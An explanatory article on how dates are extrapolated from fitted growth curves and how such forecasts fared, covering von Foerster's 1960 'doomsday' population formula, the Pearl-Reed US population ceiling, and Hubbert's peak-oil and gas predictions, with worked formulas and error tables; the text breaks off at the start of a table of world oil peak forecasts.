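# The track record of dates extrapolated from fitted growth curves

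## How is a date read off a fitted curve?

A fitted curve is a formula with constants chosen to match past data as closely as possible. Forecasters often extend such a curve beyond the last data point and read a date from it, such as the year oil production will peak or an epidemic will end. Some have used the same method to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive.

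One well-known date of this kind was 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* with that date as its title. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that a little over 8 billion people were alive when the day arrived. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the 1960 paper's error bound was five and a half years either way.

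The method behind the joke was the same one behind most dated extrapolations. The three chose a quantity (world population) and a formula in which growth keeps speeding up. They fitted the formula to 24 historical estimates (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), extended the curve, and read off the date at which it reached infinity.

### From data to a date

Each step involves a choice. The quantity must have been measured in the past, and it must stand for the event the forecaster wants to date. Oil production is a close match for peak oil because the peak is itself a feature of the production figures. The match is looser for AGI. Nobody measures "AGI" year by year, so the forecaster has to pick something measurable and argue that a certain level of it amounts to AGI.

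The choice of formula determines what kinds of date a fitted curve can give. An exponential curve has no peak, so it can't give a peak date however well it fits the data. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* warns that many simple families of curves can fit the same data, and that their value for prediction is doubtful unless the choice is based on some account of what drives the growth.

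Forecasters usually fit a curve by least squares, using a computer to search for the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. They can also take a constant from another source. The geologist M. King Hubbert did this for oil, taking the total recoverable amount from geological estimates and using the curve for the timing.

A forecaster can continue the fitted line, or start from the latest observation and apply the average growth rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, prefer the second method for technology costs. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so the effect of an unusually good or bad year persists in all later years. If a quantity grows 7% a year and its latest value lies 10% above the fitted line, the two methods give dates about 17 months apart.

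### Four families of curve

The main families of curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity gets larger. It stays fixed in exponential growth, falls in logistic growth, and rises in hyperbolic growth. The bell-shaped curve shows the amount a logistic curve adds each year.

**Exponential growth** has the formula

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the quantity after t years, p₀ is its value at the start, e is the constant 2.718…, and μ is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/μ and never changes. If μ is negative the quantity shrinks by a constant percentage instead, as the costs of many technologies do. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope μ, which makes it easy to fit.

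For example, Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar modules at $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980, or μ = −0.105. If the price kept falling at that rate, it would halve to $0.41 after 6.6 years.

**Logistic growth** starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The amount added per year is

r · Q · (1 − Q/Q∞)

where Q is the quantity so far, Q∞ is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when the ceiling has almost no effect. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. It starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0, dragging the growth rate down with it. Solving this equation gives

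Q(t) = Q∞ / (1 + e^(b − rt))

in which b fixes how far along the curve the starting point lies: b = ln(Q∞/Q₀ − 1), with Q₀ the quantity at the start and ln the natural logarithm.

With a ceiling of 1,000, a starting value of 10 and r = 0.1, which makes early growth roughly 10% a year, b is 4.6. The quantity reaches 500 in year 46, 900 in year 68 and 990 in year 92. It approaches 1,000 ever more slowly but never reaches it.

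If growth is logistic, the percentage growth rate plotted against Q falls along a straight line, from r at Q = 0 to zero at the ceiling, Q = Q∞. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling by drawing a line through the points so far and extending it to the horizontal axis.

**Bell-shaped growth and decline** describes the yearly flow that builds up a logistic total. If Q is all the oil extracted to date, the bell-shaped curve P gives the oil extracted per year:

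P(t) = r · Q∞ · e^(b − rt) / (1 + e^(b − rt))²

The symbols keep their meanings, except that Q∞ now stands for the ultimately recoverable resource, the total amount that will ever be extracted, which equals the area under the curve. Output peaks at t = b/r, when half of the total has been extracted, and the peak height is rQ∞/4. With the numbers above, output starts at about 1 unit a year, peaks at 25 units a year in year 46, and falls back to 1 by year 92. The formula makes the decline mirror the rise, but output from real oil fields need not be symmetric. Other formulas produce bell curves with different shapes.

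**Hyperbolic growth** is the kind that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted:

N(t) = K / (T − t)^k

Here N is the quantity, K sets its scale, T is the critical time, and k controls how sharply the curve bends upward. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction goes to zero and N goes to infinity. If K = 1,000, k = 1 and T = 100 years, the quantity is 10 at the start, 20 after 50 years, 40 after 75 and 80 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into the 100 years. For the 1960 population formula, Shendruk calculates a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025.

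### What would count as the date coming true

These curves yield four kinds of date, and they are not equally easy to check.

| Kind of date | Curve that yields it | The date comes true if |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a threshold | Any of the four, provided the curve gets that high (or that low) | The measured quantity passes the chosen level at about that time |
| Passing a peak | Bell-shaped | Output is highest at about that time and never climbs back |
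| Reaching a ceiling | Logistic | The quantity comes within a stated distance of the predicted ceiling and levels off |
| Reaching infinity | Hyperbolic | It cannot, for any physical quantity |

A threshold date is the easiest to score, but the score only covers whether the quantity crossed the chosen level on schedule. The event that the level was supposed to represent may not have happened.

Peaks take longer to confirm, because a later year may still beat the record. Their exact year is also hard to predict. In the worked example above, output stays within 5% of its maximum for about nine years, so an ordinary recession or price shock could put the highest year almost anywhere in that period. A forecast that misses a peak by a few years is therefore a smaller failure than it sounds, and one that gets the exact year right is partly lucky.

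A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so "saturation in 2040" is meaningless unless the forecaster states what percentage of the ceiling counts as saturation. In the example, the curve reaches 99% of the ceiling 24 years after it reaches 90%.

A critical time, the date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity, is best understood as the latest date by which the formula must have failed, because no real quantity can become infinite. Observers can check whether the doubling times keep shrinking as the formula predicts in the years before it. A forecaster who also claims that something dramatic will happen around the critical time needs a separate argument for that.

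### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection is a claim about what will happen if growth continues in a given way. IPP's entry *Population projections* puts population projections in the second group and calls them a coherent working-out of stated assumptions. Strictly speaking, a projection can be wrong only if it contains an arithmetic mistake.

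The demographer Nathan Keyfitz traced the distinction between projections and forecasts in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984). Early demographers called their figures for the future "estimates". When birth rates rose unexpectedly in the mid-1940s, the published figures turned out to be badly wrong. Demand was too strong for statistical agencies to stop publishing, so they adopted the word "projection", which shielded them from blame. Users still treated the numbers as forecasts, reasoning that an official body would choose assumptions it thought reasonable. Keyfitz called the arrangement a useful fiction. He noted that by 1982 the United Nations had largely dropped it and was describing its middle series as the more likely course of events.

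Publishing several series at once also stresses the "if". The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, observe that high and low variants usually mark the edges of what the demographers consider likely, but rarely come with a stated probability, so users can't tell how often the truth should fall between them.

Von Foerster's paper can be read as either a forecast or a conditional projection. Its title states a date without qualification, but its subtitle adds the condition "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster plainly did not believe in the date and expected people to bring their numbers under control. The historian Alan MacEachern is less sure what he meant. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes von Foerster defending the article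 with spirit against critical letters while remaining deadpan throughout. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists a 1962 *Science* article by von Foerster and the same two colleagues, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

Some projections only give the date that follows if the fitted trend continues, so it would be unfair to score every projection as a firm prediction. But readers do plan around published dates, and if that condition excused every miss, there would be nothing to score. A reasonable compromise is to check whether the trend continued, for how long, and whether the author gave any reason at the time to expect that it would.

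### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the **date error**, the actual date minus the forecast date. If the forecast is 2000 and the event happens in 2012, the date error is +12 years. If the event has not happened yet, only the minimum error is known, and it grows every year. If the forecast is the date when the curve reaches infinity, there is no actual date to subtract from, so the only possible comparison is between the predicted and measured quantities before that date.

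Averaging many forecasts can hide large errors, because misses in opposite directions cancel. The National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections* therefore reports two averages. For 1972 projections of national populations in 2000, the average miss was 18%, ignoring direction. The bias, which is the average when overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative, was 8%. The mean miss in country projections also grew with the length of the projection, from below 5% at five years to 17% at thirty.

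A predicted date can miss for different reasons. One is **parameter error**, which is uncertainty about a curve's constants, assuming that its form is right. If solar prices fall by 8% or 12% a year instead of 10%, a tenfold drop takes 28 or 18 years instead of 22. Hyperbolic curves can be far more sensitive to their constants. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the 1960 formula, and reports that a critical time around 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit if k rises from 0.99 to 1.17. That fit was judged by eye, so it does not refute the published margin of five and a half years, but it makes the margin look optimistic.

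**Model error** arises when the curve's form is wrong or stops applying. An exponential curve with the same start and early growth rate as the logistic example above is at 27.2 after ten years, while the logistic curve is at 26.7, a difference too small to detect in most real data. Yet the exponential curve passes 900 in year 45 and the logistic curve in year 68, and the logistic curve never reaches 2,000. A margin of error calculated from the fit doesn't include model error, because the calculation assumes the formula is correct. Cohen's complaint that the 1960 paper made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children was about model error.

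The National Academies also list errors of expert judgment and random variation as causes, and concede that it is not always possible to tell from the data which cause was responsible. Random variation alone can make a date wrong. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, forecast errors grow with time even if the forecaster knows every constant.

**Calibration** means agreement between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster gives a hundred 90% ranges, about ninety should contain the truth. One forecast can hardly show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. Judging calibration takes a set of forecasts, preferably ones whose errors do not all share one cause. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges based on how far the past data strayed from the fitted curve were too narrow.

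A **hindcast** tests a forecasting method on past data, since waiting decades for forecasts to mature is seldom practical. The tester picks a past date, fits the method to the data available up to then, and scores its forecasts against what followed. Farmer and Lafond did this with cost data for 53 technologies. A hindcast is a much harder test than checking how well a curve fits, because it scores the method on data not used in the fit, and any abrupt change of trend in those later years counts against the method. It is still easier than real forecasting, because the tester already knows what happened and may have chosen the formula or the examples with that knowledge in mind.

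## What happened to the dates fitted to population growth?

Population forecasts are fairly easy to check because governments keep counting people. Two well-known fits failed in opposite directions. In 1920 two American scientists published a logistic curve for the population of the United States, but the population passed the curve's ceiling in the 1960s. In 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and it ended up far above the actual population. Both curves matched the past closely and gave usable forecasts for about thirty years.

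### A ceiling for the United States

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted their logistic curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give its final form as

P(t) = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · e^(−0.03133t))

where P is the population in millions and t is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is therefore 197.27 million. The curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, which is enough to fix its three constants, and it comes within 3.3% of the other ten.

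Pearl and Reed's curve reaches half its ceiling in 1914, four years after the last census they used. The yearly increase on the curve was still growing when the data ended, so they had to infer the ceiling from how fast the percentage growth rate had been falling.

The table compares the forecasts with the census counts, in millions. It also includes a second curve, which Pearl, Reed and Joseph Kish fitted in 1940. The counts from 1960 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

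| Year | 1920 curve | 1940 refit | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 (+1.6%) | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 (−0.3%) | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 (+3.7%) | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 (−1.3%) | 143.8 (−4.6%) | 150.7 |
| 1960 | 159.2 (−11%) | 153.0 (−15%) | 179.3 |
| 2000 | 184.7 (−34%) | 174.3 (−38%) | 281.4 |
| 2020 | 190.3 (−43%) | 178.8 (−46%) | 331.4 |

The logistic curve was an excellent forecast of the country's population for forty years after the last data point. At every census through 1950, it was closer than a much cruder method, a straight line that adds 16 million people every decade, as the country did between 1900 and 1910. From 1960 on, the straight line was closer. For 2020 it gives 268 million, which is 19% too low, while the logistic curve is 43% too low.

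The errors look worse when expressed as dates. The 1920 curve reaches 180 million in 1990, but the census counted 179 million in 1960, a date error of about −30 years. The 1940 refit reaches 179 million in 2020, a date error of about −60 years. By 1970 the count was 203 million, above the ceilings of both curves.

The 1940 count came in well below the old curve's forecast, after a decade in which the Depression held down births and immigration. Pearl and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether this was a passing fluctuation or a new trend, and that the 1950 census would help to settle it. They published a new curve anyway, partly as a token of good faith, because they had promised to revise if conditions changed. Including the low count reduced the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve fitted all sixteen censuses better than the old one, with a typical miss of 0.88 million people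 instead of 1.37 million, but it gave worse forecasts once the baby boom began.

Pearl and Reed had always said they expected a population to stay on their curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions of growth. This condition is sensible, and it arguably covers the baby boom. But it could also cover almost any other miss, because they gave no way of telling beforehand which changes would be serious enough. It would therefore have been of little use to someone planning schools or railways in 1940.

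### Turning the logistic assumption around

Von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They knew the logistic curve and accepted that it fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, where crowding makes individuals compete. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three proposed that a larger human population forms a stronger coalition against nature and grows faster for that reason. In symbols, the growth rate per person rises with the population N:

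growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Multiplying by N gives the number of people added per year:

dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The case k = 1 shows why this leads to infinity at a finite date. When the population doubles, its percentage growth rate also doubles, so it adds four times as many people a year. The inverse of the population, 1/N, therefore falls by the same amount, a₀, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date. As 1/N approaches zero, N goes to infinity. For other values of k, the same steps give the general hyperbola, N = K / (T − t)^k.

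The three searched the literature for estimates of past world population and threw out any that looked like copies of one another. That left 24, running from about the time of Christ to the 1950s. A least-squares fit gave these constants:

- T, the critical time: 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K, the scale: 179 billion ± 14 billion
- k, the sharpness of the bend: 0.990 ± 0.009

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, which is small for data that cover two thousand years and include a good deal of guesswork.

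Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot claimed that, with their formula and the population evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They put the margin in 1960 at about ten years. These margins are not a track record, because all of them were measured against the date from the researchers' own fit. At best, they show earlier fits getting closer to the 1960 fit.

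Newer population estimates make even that doubtful. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted a closely related formula to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and got a critical time of 3130. On this evidence, a prediction by Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, would have been about 1,100 years out. Yakovenko finds that growth sped up sharply around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and that the hyperbola that gives a date in this century describes only the period after that.

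The 1960 paper noted that its formula also fails when run backwards, because it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe.

### When did growth leave the hyperbola?

The next table gives the formula's value at the start of each year and the actual population, both in billions. The actual figures for 1990, 2000 and 2020 are UN estimates. The earlier ones come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), which lists the years in which the population passed a round number.

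| Year | Formula | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | −12% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | −7% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | +11% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, also says the formula gives a population above 25 billion for 2020. By then the predicted population was growing by almost 4 billion a year.

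The real population was ahead of the formula at first and later fell far behind. The formula gives a population of 4 billion in 1980, six years after the world reached it, and 8 billion in late 2003, which the world didn't reach until 2022.

Writers disagree about when the formula stopped matching population growth. The historian MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to decline only around 1993, and Shendruk also puts the break in the 1990s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the start of the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

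Growth rates explain most of this disagreement. The formula's growth rate is k/(T − t), which comes to 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.7% in 1970 and 2.1% in 1980. According to Johansen and Sornette, the real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1970. Around 1970, then, the world's population was growing faster than the formula's, and its total was moving ahead. By 1980 the real rate had fallen below the formula's, but the formula's total did not catch up until the mid-1990s. A comparison of totals alone in 1993 would have shown nearly perfect agreement, although the formula's growth rate was by then 2.9%, higher than the world's had ever been.

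Population growth slowed because fertility fell. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Johansen and Sornette summarize, helps explain why population then stopped following the hyperbola. Kremer assumed that more people produce more ideas, that ideas raise output, and that output per person stays at subsistence level because any gain goes into feeding a larger population. Those assumptions give exactly the k = 1 hyperbola. The subsistence assumption fails once families use higher output to live better instead of having more children, and more ideas then no longer mean faster population growth. The formula did not predict this change because it was fitted almost entirely to estimates from before it happened.

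### How critics judged the date

Demographers attacked the 1960 paper soon after it appeared. *Science* retold the dispute in October 2026, and Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) carries a long excerpt. One objection was that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This rules out only the last year and a half of the curve, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. It did fail, but more slowly than he predicted, at least judged by total population.

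The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the episode in the same journal in 2026, under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In the sentence Slashdot quotes, he calls the failure a warning against extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances. Yakovenko's results support this. The 1960 authors believed they were extending a 2,000-year-old pattern, but the steep part of their curve came from about 250 years of industrial growth.

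Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. In his account, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves, and to push people to control population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. The last part of the 1960 paper fits this reading. In it, the three authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

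The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer, but the remedy in the paper was a better guide to the next sixty years than the date in its title. Rocha's defence clears von Foerster of believing in an infinite population. But von Foerster and his co-authors also gave an error margin and said they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, so readers had some reason to take the fit seriously.

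### Later fits and what they take the singularity to mean

After that failure, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette refitted the curve in 2001, using UN population data up to 1998, and got a critical time of 2052 ± 10. Their range of 2042 to 2062 doesn't overlap the 1960 range of 2021 to 2032.

Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain hyperbola, leaving the critical time free, and got 2078. They considered this unreliable and added oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. The new formula had seven constants and fitted about four times more closely, though extra constants nearly always improve a fit. It gave two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and they preferred 2056 because it fitted better.

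They got the margin of ten years by repeating the fit on eight versions of the data, most of which left out a few of the earliest or latest points. The version that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different answer, and they excluded it from the range even though it was the closest they came to a hindcast. The ± 10 therefore measures how much the date moves when a few points change. It doesn't allow for the plain hyperbola or the second solution, which both give dates well outside that range.

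They also claimed that the world economy was heading for the same critical time. For total world output, they set the date themselves, trying 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that the curve described the data satisfactorily. For the Dow Jones index of US share prices, they used an even more elaborate formula and discarded most of the solutions because the constants looked unreasonable. The best of the remaining five gave 2053.

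From this economic fit, Johansen and Sornette forecast that the Dow, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The index was only a few years late, first closing above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. This is weak evidence for a singularity, because steady growth of just under 7% a year gives the same forecasts for 2018 and 2020. The forecasts differ from steady growth only after 2020, when the index would have had to grow by more than 16% a year to get from 40,000 to 100,000 in 2026.

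Johansen and Sornette treat the 2052 singularity as a mathematical idealization of an abrupt change of regime, comparable to a phase transition such as water turning to ice, and not as a forecast of infinite population. They argue that such changes are smoother in real systems, so the slowdown in growth since 1970 means that humanity has already entered the transition. Their scenarios include a severe recession, a balanced economy built on knowledge, and the colonization of other planets.

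This reading makes the date very hard to test. Accelerating growth up to 1970 and slowing growth afterwards both count as evidence for the singularity. The forecast excludes very little, since it allows for collapse, balance or renewed expansion, and the authors don't say what conditions in 2062 would show that they were wrong.

Yakovenko's reading is easier to check. He plotted 1/N against time and found that from about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line, which would hit zero in 2030. He takes this as confirmation of the 1960 pattern with a slightly later date. (Other hyperbolas fit the data up to 2000 decently too, with dates of 2040 or 2050.) After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To follow them, he changed the formula so that 1/N comes close to zero and then turns back up. Near the critical time, his curve is

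N(t) = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

where C sets the scale, T is 2030, and τ is a cutoff of 32 years that keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero. Far from 2030 the cutoff hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. At T the population reaches its maximum, C/τ, or 8.23 billion people. So for Yakovenko the singularity is the date of a population peak.

The formula itself puts the peak at the critical time and makes the decline mirror the rise, so the population would have to fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the same hyperbola with a different cutoff, in which the population levels off at a ceiling and never declines. Yakovenko rejects that version because it fits recent data badly. His forecast also differs from the UN's middle scenario, in which the population peaks in the mid-2080s.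 The 2030 date is much less precise than it looks, because Yakovenko allows that the decline could come a decade or two later without altering his main findings.

Yakovenko's predicted peak population may prove wrong before his predicted peak date does. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) cites UN data that put the current population at around 8.3 billion. That is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. His curve rises by only about 60 million people between 2026 and 2030, while the world has lately been adding roughly 70 million a year.

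## Did oil, gas and coal peak when the curves said?

Fossil fuels look easier to forecast than populations because the Earth holds a fixed amount of oil, gas and coal. Production has to peak and decline eventually, and a bell-shaped curve is a reasonable first guess. The best-known peak dates come from Hubbert, who worked for Shell. In March 1956 he told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production peaked in 1970 and mostly fell until 2008, then rose again and passed the 1970 record in 2018.

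### Hubbert's method in 1956

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from two facts about any nonrenewable resource: production begins and ends at zero, and the area under the curve of yearly production equals the total amount ever extracted. Subtracting past production from that total gives the area left under the rest of the curve.

Hubbert based his total for U.S. oil on other geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated that the country's land area would yield 110 billion barrels with the production practices of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. An independent estimate by Wallace Pratt was 144 billion.

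Next Hubbert drew the curve by hand, on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. The area under the whole curve could cover six rectangles, and past production already filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to come later, but old fields run down slowly, so he had to leave room for a long decline. He found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions and peaked far from 1965.

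A rough calculation gives the same date. The country had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956 and was producing about 2.4 billion a year, so it would reach 75 billion, half of the 150 billion, in about nine years, around 1965.

Hubbert drew another curve for 200 billion barrels in case 150 billion was too low. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of East Texas, but it moved the peak only to about 1970. The shift was small because part of the extra oil comes out after the peak, and rising production uses up the rest in a few years.

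Hubbert knew that some regions had more than one peak. In Illinois, production rose and fell after 1905, when geologists were looking for oil from surface clues. It reached a second, much higher peak in 1940, after they started using seismographs, and Hubbert expected a third cycle there. But he drew a single peak for the country as a whole. He noted that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground, but thought that better techniques would slow the decline after the peak and hardly affect its date.

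### The formula and the straight line

In 1962 Hubbert switched to a logistic curve for the total oil extracted to date. The physicist Alfred Cavallo describes the fit in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). Hubbert plotted US data from 1911 to 1961 and chose the constants by eye. He got an eventual total of 170 billion barrels and an initial growth rate of 6.9% a year, which put the peak at about 1967. Since the total might be as high as 225 billion, his range for the peak extended to 1973.

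The logistic form also offered a way to estimate the total from production figures alone, without geological data. Bentley and Boyle (2008), in *Global Oil Production*, trace the method to a paper that Hubbert published in 1982. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the cumulative quantity rises. For oil, that rate is the year's production as a fraction of all production to date. A forecaster fits a line to the points and extends it to zero, where cumulative production equals the ultimately recoverable resource.

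### The US forecasts against the record

The table compares the 1956 forecasts for the United States with what happened. Oil is in billions of barrels and gas in trillions of cubic feet.

| Forecast | Peak forecast | First peak | Output in 2025 | Total forecast | Extracted to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, main estimate | about 1965 | 1970, at 3.5 a year | 5.0 | 150 | 239 by 2021 |
| Oil, higher estimate | about 1970, at 3.0 a year | 1970, at 3.5 a year | 5.0 | 200 | 239 by 2021 |
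| Gas | about 1970, at 14 a year | 1973, at 21.7 a year | 39 | 850 | about 1,560 by 2025 |

Hubbert did well on the date of the 1970 peak in US oil production, though later accounts often make his forecast look better than it was. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*, for example, treats the curve that peaks in 1970 as his famous prediction. That curve assumes 200 billion barrels, which the 1956 paper presents as an allowance for error. The paper's actual estimate was 150 billion, which put the peak in 1965. A fair reading is that he gave a range of 1965 to 1970 and the peak came at the late end. His success also owed less to luck than it would have if the peak had been flatter. In the Department of Energy's annual figures, production is within 5% of its maximum only from 1969 to 1973.

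Hubbert predicted the height of the US oil peak less accurately than its date. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives the peak of his higher curve as 3 billion barrels a year. Actual production in 1970 was 3.5 billion, so even that curve was about 15% too low.

The decline at first followed the shape of the curve. The fairest comparison leaves out Alaska, whose oil came later and lifted national production to a smaller peak in 1985. The US Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010* gives separate figures for the other states. Production there rose from 6.3 million barrels a day in 1954 to 9.4 million in 1970, and was back to 6.4 million by 1987. The rise took 16 years and the fall 17, about as expected from a symmetrical curve. After that, production declined more slowly than the formula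 predicted. The 1962 curve gives 1.6 million barrels a day for 2008, but these states produced 4.3 million that year, and the whole country 4.95 million.

The forecast failed completely from 2009. Drillers had learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock so that oil can flow out. Production reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, up from 9.64 million in 1970, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019). EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports a record of 13.7 million for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. A peak date is right only if production never exceeds that year's level again, so 1970 looked right for 48 years. If 2025 proves to be the highest year, which EIA doesn't expect, the date error will be +55 years for the higher curve and +60 for the main one.

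The gas forecast missed by more. EIA's *U.S. Dry Natural Gas Production* (2025) shows a peak in 1973, only three years later than Hubbert forecast, but production had already passed his maximum of 14 trillion cubic feet in 1963. It fell by about a quarter from 1973 to 1986, then recovered and passed the 1973 record in 2011. EIA's *The United States set record energy production in 2025, again* (2026) reports that production reached 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025.

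Hubbert's estimate of the total US gas supply, 850 trillion cubic feet, was too low even before shale drilling took off. He counted 130 trillion cubic feet produced by the end of 1955. Adding EIA's yearly figures to that shows that the country had extracted all 850 trillion by about 1998, and it still produced 19 trillion that year. Even if production had stayed at his predicted maximum of 14 trillion a year since 1956, more than 100 trillion would have been left by then.

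### How well do production figures fix the total?

The straight-line plot has a poor record for US oil too. By the end of 1970 the country had extracted about 95 billion barrels, 3.7% of them in that year. By the end of 2008 it had extracted about 198 billion, 0.9% of them in that year. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 230 billion barrels, but the country had already extracted 239 billion by 2021, according to the geophysicist David Deming, a critic of Hubbert.

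An article in World Oil (2009) estimated that the United States had about 40 billion barrels of oil left. Its method, based partly on Hubbert's, used only past production. It made no assumptions about prices, geology, politics or technology, on the grounds that the equation already accounted for them or that they mattered little. The country produced roughly 40 billion barrels in the next 13 years, and another 5 billion in 2025 alone.

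Cavallo refitted Hubbert's 1962 data with modern software, trying totals from 150 billion to 600 billion barrels and fitting the other constants to each. All of the curves scored between 0.9946 and 0.9991, where 1 is a perfect fit, so the fit gave no good reason to prefer one total over another four times as large. The total of 150 billion fitted best, which puts the peak in 1964. Cavallo argues that observers in 1962 could have rejected this total, because US wells then had 3.6 million barrels a day of unused capacity on top of production of 7.1 million. In his view, Hubbert's forecast worked because his total of 170 billion agreed with most of the serious geological estimates of the time.

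In *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, written for a review commissioned by the UK Energy Research Centre, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) tested curve-fitting on data from several oil-producing regions. They varied the type of curve, the number of curves added together, the length of the data series, and whether they fitted production or discoveries. These choices could produce inconsistent estimates of the total recoverable resource for the same region.

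Sorrell and Speirs find several faults with curve fitting. The theory behind the curves is weak, and it leaves out prices and politics. A curve can't predict a new cycle of discovery or production, and adding more cycles to match past bumps risks fitting noise. Forecasters who fit curves to discoveries also tend to overlook that estimates for known fields usually grow as companies develop them. They judge that these faults are more likely to make the estimated total too low than too high, and so have probably made forecasts too pessimistic. A later paper, *Using growth curves to forecast regional resource recovery* (2013), reaches the same conclusion and adds that the error ranges are wider than people commonly assume.

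Sorrell and Speirs advise using the method alongside other techniques, and expect it to become more reliable as a region's exploration matures. That seems sensible, but it can be hard to tell when a region is mature. By 2008 the US had been producing oil for almost 150 years, yet the straight-line estimate of its total production still proved wrong within 13 years.

### Dates for the world oil peak

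Hubbert applied his 1956 method to the whole world. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a maximum of 35 million barrels a day, about two and a half times production at the time, which put the peak at about 2000. Production had already passed that maximum by 1977, when it was 59 million barrels a day, and in 2018 it was 93 million. His date was therefore at least 18 years too early.

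Bentley and Boyle list dozens of later forecasts, including these:

| Forecast | Assumed total, billions of barrels | World peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 |
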